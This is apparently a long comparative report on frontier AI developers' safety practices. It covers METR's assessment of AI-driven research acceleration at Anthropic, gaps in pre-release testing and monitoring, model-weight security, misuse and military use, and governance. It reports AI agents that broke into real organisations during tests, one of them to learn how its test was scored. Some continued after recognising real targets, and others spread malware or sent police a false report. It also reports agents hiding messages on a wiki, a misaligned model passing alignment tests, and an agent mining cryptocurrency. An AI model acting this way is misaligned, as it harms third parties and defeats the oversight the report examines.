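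There is little evidence yet of what the pledges have produced. METR published a major assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work had begun well before the pledge and was separate from it, so it cannot count as the pledge being kept. In the same statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called METR's work a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. Pistillo and colleagues note that existing laws and policies largely do not require companies to let embedded evaluators examine how they hand research over to AI, so neither company would necessarily break a law by letting its promise lapse. To judge the pledges, outsiders would need to know who chooses the evaluators, which models and records the evaluators can see, and whether they can publish a finding the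 company dislikes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of this was due to AI doing part of the research. The question matters for safety because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold because there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of progress and the model seemed far from able to replace senior researchers. The company's own responsible scaling officer made the second judgement.

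Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration.

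The figure is a more reliable measure of benchmark progress than of research in general, because it covers well-specified tasks. METR's own staff disagreed about some of the estimates. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, but this came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey.

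The public can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, reveal that there were redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on how much faster research could become. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too.

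His argument is plausible and also convenient for a company with trade secrets. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full evidence without revealing it to competitors, which would address most of his concern.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, also agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary and a weaker source, says that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up below a factor of two, while its private version of the report said it might be higher. He adds that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. If Brinsa is right, the public version was more reassuring than the company's own analysis.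 Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

The assessment is evidence that Anthropic will let outsiders contradict it in public. It covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have fared better or been less open. The finding may also have helped Anthropic, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Publishing it is therefore weaker evidence of openness than publishing a result that would reduce sales.

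### What testing before release misses

Pre-deployment testing often starts too late to cover a model's use inside the company. OpenAI told the Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after staff had been using it widely for some time. Meta's outside testers finished before broad internal use, so earlier testing is possible. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing. METR found that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, accounted for much of the speed-up at Anthropic. Readers of system cards would not have known what those models could do.

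Companies monitor internal agents, but people look at very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research estimate from Anthropic's figures that automated monitors on its main internal platform flag about 100,000 of perhaps 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts. The researchers infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding sessions reach a human reviewer. Reviewing such a small share would be acceptable if the automated monitors reliably found the serious cases. Apollo Research has tested monitors at both companies by planting bad behaviour, but no one has published a similar test of the human reviewers.

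Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests did not distinguish it from the models the company sells. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Tests of dangerous knowledge are less affected because a correct answer is hard to fake, but a model could still pretend not to know.

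Mistakes matter most with open-weight models because the developer cannot undo a release, so testers should measure what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, by training a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai reported no such test for the flagship models in the Institute's evidence.

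## How well companies protect their models from theft and misuse by insiders

Most of the safeguards described in a system card work only while the company controls the model. If someone steals the weights, the company cannot refuse dangerous requests to the stolen copy, watch it for misuse or withdraw it. A thief, like anyone who downloads an open model, could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards caution.

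Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating about 750 words with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

Every company therefore has a commercial reason to guard its weights, whatever its mission. A safety mission ought to show in protections that the business does not strictly need, such as expensive defences against foreign governments or limits on what the company's own executives can do with a model.

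### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the type of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Part of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once | Multifactor login and regular software updates |
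| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, and a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Critical protections built into hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection |

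SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Strong defences in one place also cannot make up for weak ones elsewhere. If a researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief can steal that copy.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to make it available to companies by 2028 or 2029. It describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft would cut the development network off from the internet and require two cleared people in the most sensitive rooms. Its tight limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company that expects to build highly dangerous models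 could be faulted for not preparing for SL5, though not for falling short of it today, since secure buildings and chips take years to develop.

RAND offered its security levels as guidance for security teams, not as a certification standard. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. A company claiming to have reached SL4 would therefore need to explain a lot about what it meant.

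### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it placed Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security aimed at non-state attackers. Sensitive actions need a second person's approval, and Anthropic controls which software runs on staff computers. It also limits how fast data can leave its systems. Frontier models take up terabytes, so copying one under this limit would take a long time, giving the security team more chance to notice.

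RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, but Anthropic's similarly named ASL-3 security standard excludes some of them. In mid-May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic removed both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard covers. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) lists this as a minor revision in its policy history, but the change was not minor, because a skilled employee who already has access is among the people best placed to copy a model. Anthropic did show the change in a marked-up copy.

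In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. In February it moved tougher security, roughly SL4, into its industry-wide recommendations for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. For models that could automate research, it also recommends that companies be able to show that even malicious staff with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not get much help from a model in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and to log all critical development work, then have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. The gap between this plan and the recommendation may already matter, because METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for automated research.

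Google DeepMind sets its security targets directly in RAND's levels, which makes them the easiest to compare with a public definition. Its September 2025 framework recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. For biological weapons, though, SL2 is a lower target than Anthropic's ASL-3.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists controls for models rated High, including layered defences, restricted access and regular validation by outside auditors, but does not specify a RAND level. In its framework from the same year, Meta restricts its most dangerous models to a small group of experts and promises to prevent theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta to decide how much security it can afford. xAI claimed in 2025 that its security could keep critical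 model information from motivated non-state attackers. That is close to Anthropic's claim, but xAI explains much less about how it meets it.

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published no safety framework in which to make such a promise.

### Which claims outsiders have checked

No outsider appears to have published an assessment of whether any of these companies could stop the attackers it names. METR came closest when it attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents, but it was testing defences against misbehaving AI, not human thieves. The test is still relevant because Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider. That danger became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations.

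Outsiders often do not know what security level a company has reached, or whether its claims are true. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that companies' levels are not public and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. Any company that allows this would fail RAND's benchmark for SL2. The speaker was describing AI developers in general, so the remark is not evidence against any particular company.

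The Future of Life Institute's Safety Index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on this and the Institute cannot verify what they do say. The index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute, since a company can carefully test whether its model can hack others and still have weak security itself. SaferAI's criteria include measures against theft, but only as written commitments.

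Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. Companies usually offer certificates instead. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. Both show that an outsider has examined evidence, but the company chooses which systems the auditor examines, often the ones that hold customer data. Neither shows that the company could stop a criminal gang from copying the model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba Cloud all advertise ISO 27001 certification, so it does not help distinguish the safety-branded developers from the rest.

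Compliance with a tougher government standard, such as the US FedRAMP High rules for cloud services, would be more informative about a company's security. RAND includes FedRAMP High in its SL4 benchmark, but only as one item in a long list.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security directly, including protections against the theft of models and user data. The auditors would read confidential records, interview staff and publish a summary. Each finding would expire when the conditions it was based on changed, because an assessment of a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

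### Breaches, leaks and insider cases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. However, RAND had already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the company had given copies to outsiders, and someone with access passed them on. Whether these leaks count as theft depends partly on the definition.

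The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, and skilled intruders usually go undetected for years.

The cases that have become public since the start of 2025 are less serious.

| Company | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | The security firm Wiz found an open database containing users' chats and secret keys |
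| Meta | Fixed January 2025 | A flaw let people using Meta's chatbot see other users' prompts and the replies |
| xAI | May 2025 | The journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee had left a working key to private models on a public website |
| xAI | August 2025 | xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took trade secrets before joining OpenAI |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken business customers' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, one of its suppliers |
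| Google | January 2026 | A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023 |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had reached the Mythos model through a supplier's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating |

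None of these cases involved a known theft of weights. The Mythos case is probably the most relevant to safety, since Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. Someone who gets in as in the Mythos case, or with the xAI key, can use a model but cannot remove its safeguards, and the company can cut off access.

Ding's case is the clearest evidence on insiders. While working at Google, he took files on its AI computing systems over about a year, even though the company invests heavily in security. xAI's claim against its former engineer was unproven when it sued.

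The table shows that the safety-branded developers have had the same kinds of lapses as the others, several of them through suppliers or ordinary mistakes that SL1 and SL2 precautions should reduce. The number of cases doesn't indicate which company is least secure, because OpenAI's case, for example, is listed partly because OpenAI announced it.

A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training another model on large numbers of its answers. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its 38 methods. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic is a commercial rival of these companies, and guarding the weights would not have prevented the alleged copying.

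### Companies that publish their weights

RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the weights are public. For models that anyone can download, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai should therefore be judged on the decision to publish, given how dangerous the model is, rather than on whether they prevented its theft.

These companies still have models to protect. Alibaba keeps Qwen4-Max on its own servers, and every developer has unreleased models that it may not have finished testing. If a thief published an unreleased model, the company would lose the chance to decide whether to release it. An attacker could also plant a hidden flaw in an open model before release, and everyone who downloaded the model would get the flaw too.

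The fairest comparison is of how companies protect user data, because all nine handle it and outsiders sometimes find the failures. DeepSeek's exposed database can be compared directly with Meta's chatbot flaw, unlike the two companies' security for model weights.

Protection of research secrets is harder to compare. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five further security levels for them, matched to the same kinds of attacker. An employee can give away a training method in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data do little to protect it. A developer that publishes its methods as well as its weights has fewer secrets to protect.

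### How far a ranking can go

The evidence lets us rank companies by what they say about security, but not by how secure they are. Anthropic gives the most detail. Google DeepMind, which sets targets that a reader can look up, and OpenAI, which lists its controls, come next. Meta and xAI have said less, and the remaining four have made no comparable promise, although they have less reason to make one for their open models.

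The draft SL5 standard acknowledges four Anthropic employees, OpenAI's chief information security officer and Google DeepMind's former one, but nobody from the other six companies. This is a further sign that the safety-branded developers take the strongest attackers more seriously, although the list was unfinished and joining a working group costs far less than building a disconnected data centre.

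Developers' security can be tested directly. RAND's SL4 benchmark already calls for repeated attempts to extract the weights from a company's own systems. If several developers let the same outside team try this, and let it publish how far it got after they had fixed the vulnerabilities it found, readers could compare their defences for the first time.

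## Harms and incidents: what happened, and how openly it was reported

Frameworks, tests and security measures exist to prevent harm, so a comparison of companies should also look at the harm that occurred. Raw incident counts can mislead because they rise with how much a company's models are used and how hard the company looks for incidents.

Suppose Developer A runs its models through 100,000 risky tests, and they break into a real system once in every 20,000. It finds all five cases and publishes them. Developer B runs 10,000 tests, and its models break in once in every 2,000, but it notices and publishes only one of its five cases. B's models break in ten times as often per test, yet the public hears of one incident at B and five at A. Capability also affects the count, because a model that cannot hack will never break into anything, even if its developer is careless.

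### Agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

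OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left them connected.

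The models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data and carried on after recognising that the company existed. Mythos 5 considered that its targets might be real, wrongly rejected the idea, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke in but stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

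Fortune's headline, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026), goes further than Anthropic's account, in which internet access was already open. But Anthropic's first explanation understated the problems with its models. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 9 September, after a longer investigation, it reported two recurring faults in the models, which tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

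The September assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but could not. It then attacked a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic said this case worried it less than the other three.

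Other developers had similar cases. Pistillo and colleagues cite an 18 September Reuters article about a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. They also cite BBC News articles about Meta and about an Australian government website.

| Developer and what its agents reached | When it happened | Who made it public | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days and 8 days after the attack ended | Contained the agents, paused some training |
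| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare portal | – | BBC News, by mid-November | – | – |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | OpenAI, by 25 September | – | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | Stopped cyber evaluations, contacted the victims |
| Anthropic: a fourth organisation | January | Anthropic, 9 September | Seven to eight months | Told the victim, agreed to a METR investigation |
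| Anthropic: US government and other websites | – | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police, 9 October | – | Told the agencies, restricted internet access during tests |
| Google: three companies | – | The Wall Street Journal, by 18 September | – | – |
| Meta: one company | – | Meta, by mid-November | – | – |

Where the delay can be calculated, most of it came before the company knew of the incident. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and disclosed this a day later. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases, three more days to contact the victims and another three to publish. The January case went unnoticed until August, according to Ynet's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident*.

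Anthropic's slow detection of the intrusions is a failing, but outsiders know about it only because the company kept looking. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search, which AI agents carried out, missed the January case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more break-ins.

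By Anthropic's figures, six of the 141,006 runs reached a real organisation, or about one in 23,500. The true rate is slightly higher because Anthropic missed one case. Comparing developers on this rate would require both counts from each of them and a similar definition of a risky run.

The October cases were less serious, and Anthropic found them by extending its search to tests that were meant to have internet access and to its staff's use of Claude. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* describes models that exploited basic software flaws, bypassed access restrictions and submitted forms they should not have. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a homicide, which went to spam. Agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications.

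Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic found them in late September, but did not tell the Philadelphia police until 8 October or the White House until the day it published. The White House has since required companies to notify affected parties.

OpenAI has been less consistent. It quickly admitted to the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune reported in September that it had stayed quiet for weeks after its agents used a German wiki as a secret message board. The Insider also reported, in *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, that Transluce, an outside research laboratory, had recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

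On this evidence, Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI or Google, since it announced all its known break-ins itself. The evidence gives less support to the standard grouping of developers by safety branding, because a newspaper revealed Google's case, while Meta, which has no safety mission, announced its own.

Disclosing an incident can create legal risk for a developer. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint could oblige prosecutors to investigate, and that AI companies using such incidents for marketing were "playing with fire". Reports that a model hacked real companies also advertise what the model can do, which is a reason for some caution about the developers' motives.

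### Why the UK AISI test is not a ranking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These counts alone don't show that Anthropic did eight times worse than OpenAI.

The counts cannot support that conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the testers ran Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access, so the result is for a version that ordinary customers do not get. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs for each model, and a single run can produce several unsanctioned actions. A model that gives up early on a hard task will take fewer such actions than one that persists, even if it is no more careful. The figures also don't cover developers whose models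 UK AISI did not test.

The result is still useful evidence about Mythos 5 because it fits what Anthropic found in its own investigation. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's recklessness concerned the company most.

### Harm to users and the public

Most of the lawsuits over deaths concern the companies with the largest audiences. The Future of Life Institute collected the main cases up to June 2026, along with the companies' replies. The claims below are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

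The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to it and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safety protocols in the months before his death. A Texas couple allege that their 19-year-old son died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. OpenAI replied in the Texas case that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since updated the version he used. OpenAI told the Institute that, since GPT-5.3, it has tested models before release for mental-health risks in longer, changing conversations.

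The 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people, raises the separate question of how a company should respond to a warning. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI only banned the account, and the attacker opened another. The company first defended its decision by saying the account had not met its threshold for a credible threat. Altman later apologised and promised to refer such cases to the police more readily.

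Joel Gavalas is suing Google, alleging that Gemini drove his adult son to suicide by simulating a romantic relationship. Google says that Gemini told the man it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Google also settled five suits this year over Character.AI, a chatbot company founded by former Google employees whom Google later rehired. In its defence, Google argued that Character.AI designed and ran its own models.

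Court filings in New Mexico allege that Mark Zuckerberg approved letting minors use Meta's chatbots for romantic and sexual conversation, despite warnings from staff. Meta says the state's attorney general picked documents selectively. A jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. One of the Institute's reviewers cited that verdict against Meta, but it is weak evidence about Meta's AI because it concerned the platforms as a whole, and Meta had asked the judge to keep its AI chatbots out of the trial.

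The harm from xAI's Grok is the hardest to explain by the size of its audience. In January 2026 people used Grok on X, Musk's social network, to undress real people in photographs. Bloomberg reported that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. Researchers estimated about three million in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users, then announced on 15 January that it had blocked such edits on X. The Guardian found that the separate Grok app still made them. Three teenagers have since filed a class action.

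OpenAI and Google also offer image tools to very large audiences, but the Institute's evidence contains nothing on this scale about either. The likelier explanation is that xAI chose to release its tool with weaker limits. This is the clearest case of a developer behaving worse than its competitors in a way that exposure cannot explain.

The Institute lists no wrongful-death suit against Anthropic, which probably has far fewer consumer users than OpenAI or Google. Most of what the public knows about criminals' use of Claude comes from Anthropic itself. In 2025 it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Critics wanted more technical detail to check the claim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas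 from fraud to biological misuse. OpenAI also publishes such reports regularly.

### Military use

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all once barred military uses of their models and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. The first three did so despite their safety missions, though they differ in the limits they set.

The gravest allegation concerns Anthropic. On 28 February 2026, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed 175 to 180 people, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. The Washington Post's reporting suggests that Claude, which the US military used through a targeting system called Maven, may have been involved. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this. Its chief executive said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A military investigation was still under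 way in June.

Anthropic's two red lines are mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February it refused a Pentagon contract allowing any lawful use. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products, and Anthropic sued. Refusing seriously hurt the company, so this is some of the best evidence that it will keep a limit under pressure. The Minab case shows how much these limits leave out, because neither covers a model that helps a human choose a target.

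OpenAI agreed to supply classified networks the same month, and added language against domestic surveillance after a public backlash. In 2025 Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons, and it now says that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Meta asks governments that use its models to follow international law. xAI promotes what Grok can do for soldiers and says little about limits.

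Mistral says it sells defence systems to support European sovereignty, and it disclaims responsibility for how customers use them. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of helping the Chinese military. Alibaba and Z.ai deny it, and DeepSeek did not respond. The United States and China are rivals, so the American allegations need independent support.

### Benchmarks behind the grades

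The Institute's current harms grades combine incidents and military use with safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions that outside researchers run on every model. The four results below date from May 2026. HELM Safety tests refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and social bias. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that laws or company policies forbid. TrustLLM's topics include truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The Center for AI Safety averages results from tests of misuse, dishonesty and overconfidence, and a lower score is better.

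| Company and model | Current harms grade | HELM Safety (max 1) | AIR-Bench (max 1) | TrustLLM (max 1) | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
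| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D- | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI do well on all four, but the safety-branded group has only a small advantage overall. On AIR-Bench, its three companies average 0.85, while the four others with scores, leaving out Mistral, average 0.84. The gap is wider on the Center for AI Safety's tests, at 45 against 55, mostly because of Anthropic.

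Google DeepMind and xAI have identical scores on three benchmarks, and xAI is ahead on the fourth. Grok 4.3 was also much better than GPT-5.5 and Gemini at refusing hazardous questions about viruses. Something other than the benchmarks must therefore explain the gap between Google DeepMind's C and xAI's F, most obviously the Grok images. Meta has no benchmark results, so its D- is based entirely on its record and policies.

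Google's HELM average of 0.87 leaves out a score of zero on the social-bias test, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. Leaving it out is reasonable if the test run failed. Google's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores it averages, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. A difference of a few hundredths between two companies should not count for much.

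The remaining indicators do not clearly favour the safety-branded developers either. All nine companies train on ordinary users' data by default, with various exceptions for business customers. Anthropic asked consumers first until August 2025. Google marks its text and images as AI-made, but the Institute found no such marking on Anthropic's text. Chinese law requires labelling, so Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek do better on this than most American developers.

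### What silence can mean

Pistillo and colleagues write that the year's agent incidents involved "all leading AI companies", but the cases they cite come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and none comes from xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer.

Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba may have had no such incident. Most of the known break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during cyber tests, and these three companies have reported no tests for dangerous abilities. Their agents may also be less capable. A company that doesn't run hacking tests avoids this kind of accident, but it also doesn't learn what its model would do in a customer's hands.

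Developers that have reported no incidents may have had some without noticing, as with Anthropic's January case, or may have noticed them and not disclosed them. Chinese developers may have told only their regulators. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic and cautioned that two in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents too, which makes it less likely that no other developer has had one.

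A company's silence about incidents is stronger evidence that none occurred if the company looks hard for them and reports them readily. If a developer has a 50% chance of having had an incident, and would find and publish 81% of its incidents, hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 16%. If it would find and publish only 10%, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 47%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's silence about a given month would be mildly reassuring and Mistral's is not.

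Alibaba is an exception among the Chinese companies. During a training run, its ROME agent probed internal networks without any instruction, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers described it in their own paper. The Institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly. So a developer without a safety mission can voluntarily report an embarrassing failure. The incident also resembles the American ones closely enough to suggest that similar incidents can happen at other companies that train agents.

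Companies would struggle to report misuse of their open-weight models even if they wanted to. Anthropic can report on hackers' use of Claude because the hackers use Anthropic's servers. Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai cannot see what people do with copies of their models on other computers, so evidence of harm from those copies has to come from victims, the police and researchers such as those at Transluce.

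## Who can overrule management, and whether staff can speak

Managers decide when to release a model and, usually, whether the public hears about what goes wrong with it. Directors may have the power to overrule them, and employees may be able to warn the board, a regulator or the press.

Someone judging a company's structure should ask who appoints the directors, whose interests the directors must serve, who can stop a release against management's wishes, and whether anyone has used that power. The table gives short answers to the first three questions as of November 2026.

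| Company | Who chooses the directors | Whose interests they must serve | Who can stop a release against management's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most, founders largely decide the rest | Shareholders, the people affected and a public mission | The board in principle, but no explicit rule |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The same balance, with the mission guiding safety decisions | The Foundation's safety committee |
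| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders | No clear body |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most votes | Shareholders | No board power in its safety framework |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | SpaceX's shareholders | No defined authority |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Their shareholders | Their shareholders | No published rule |

None of the nine companies appears to have publicly reported a board, trust or committee halting a release that management wanted.

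Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to show the difference this makes. Twitter's directors had to accept a price far above what their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they doubted that Musk would run it fairly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken those doubts into account.

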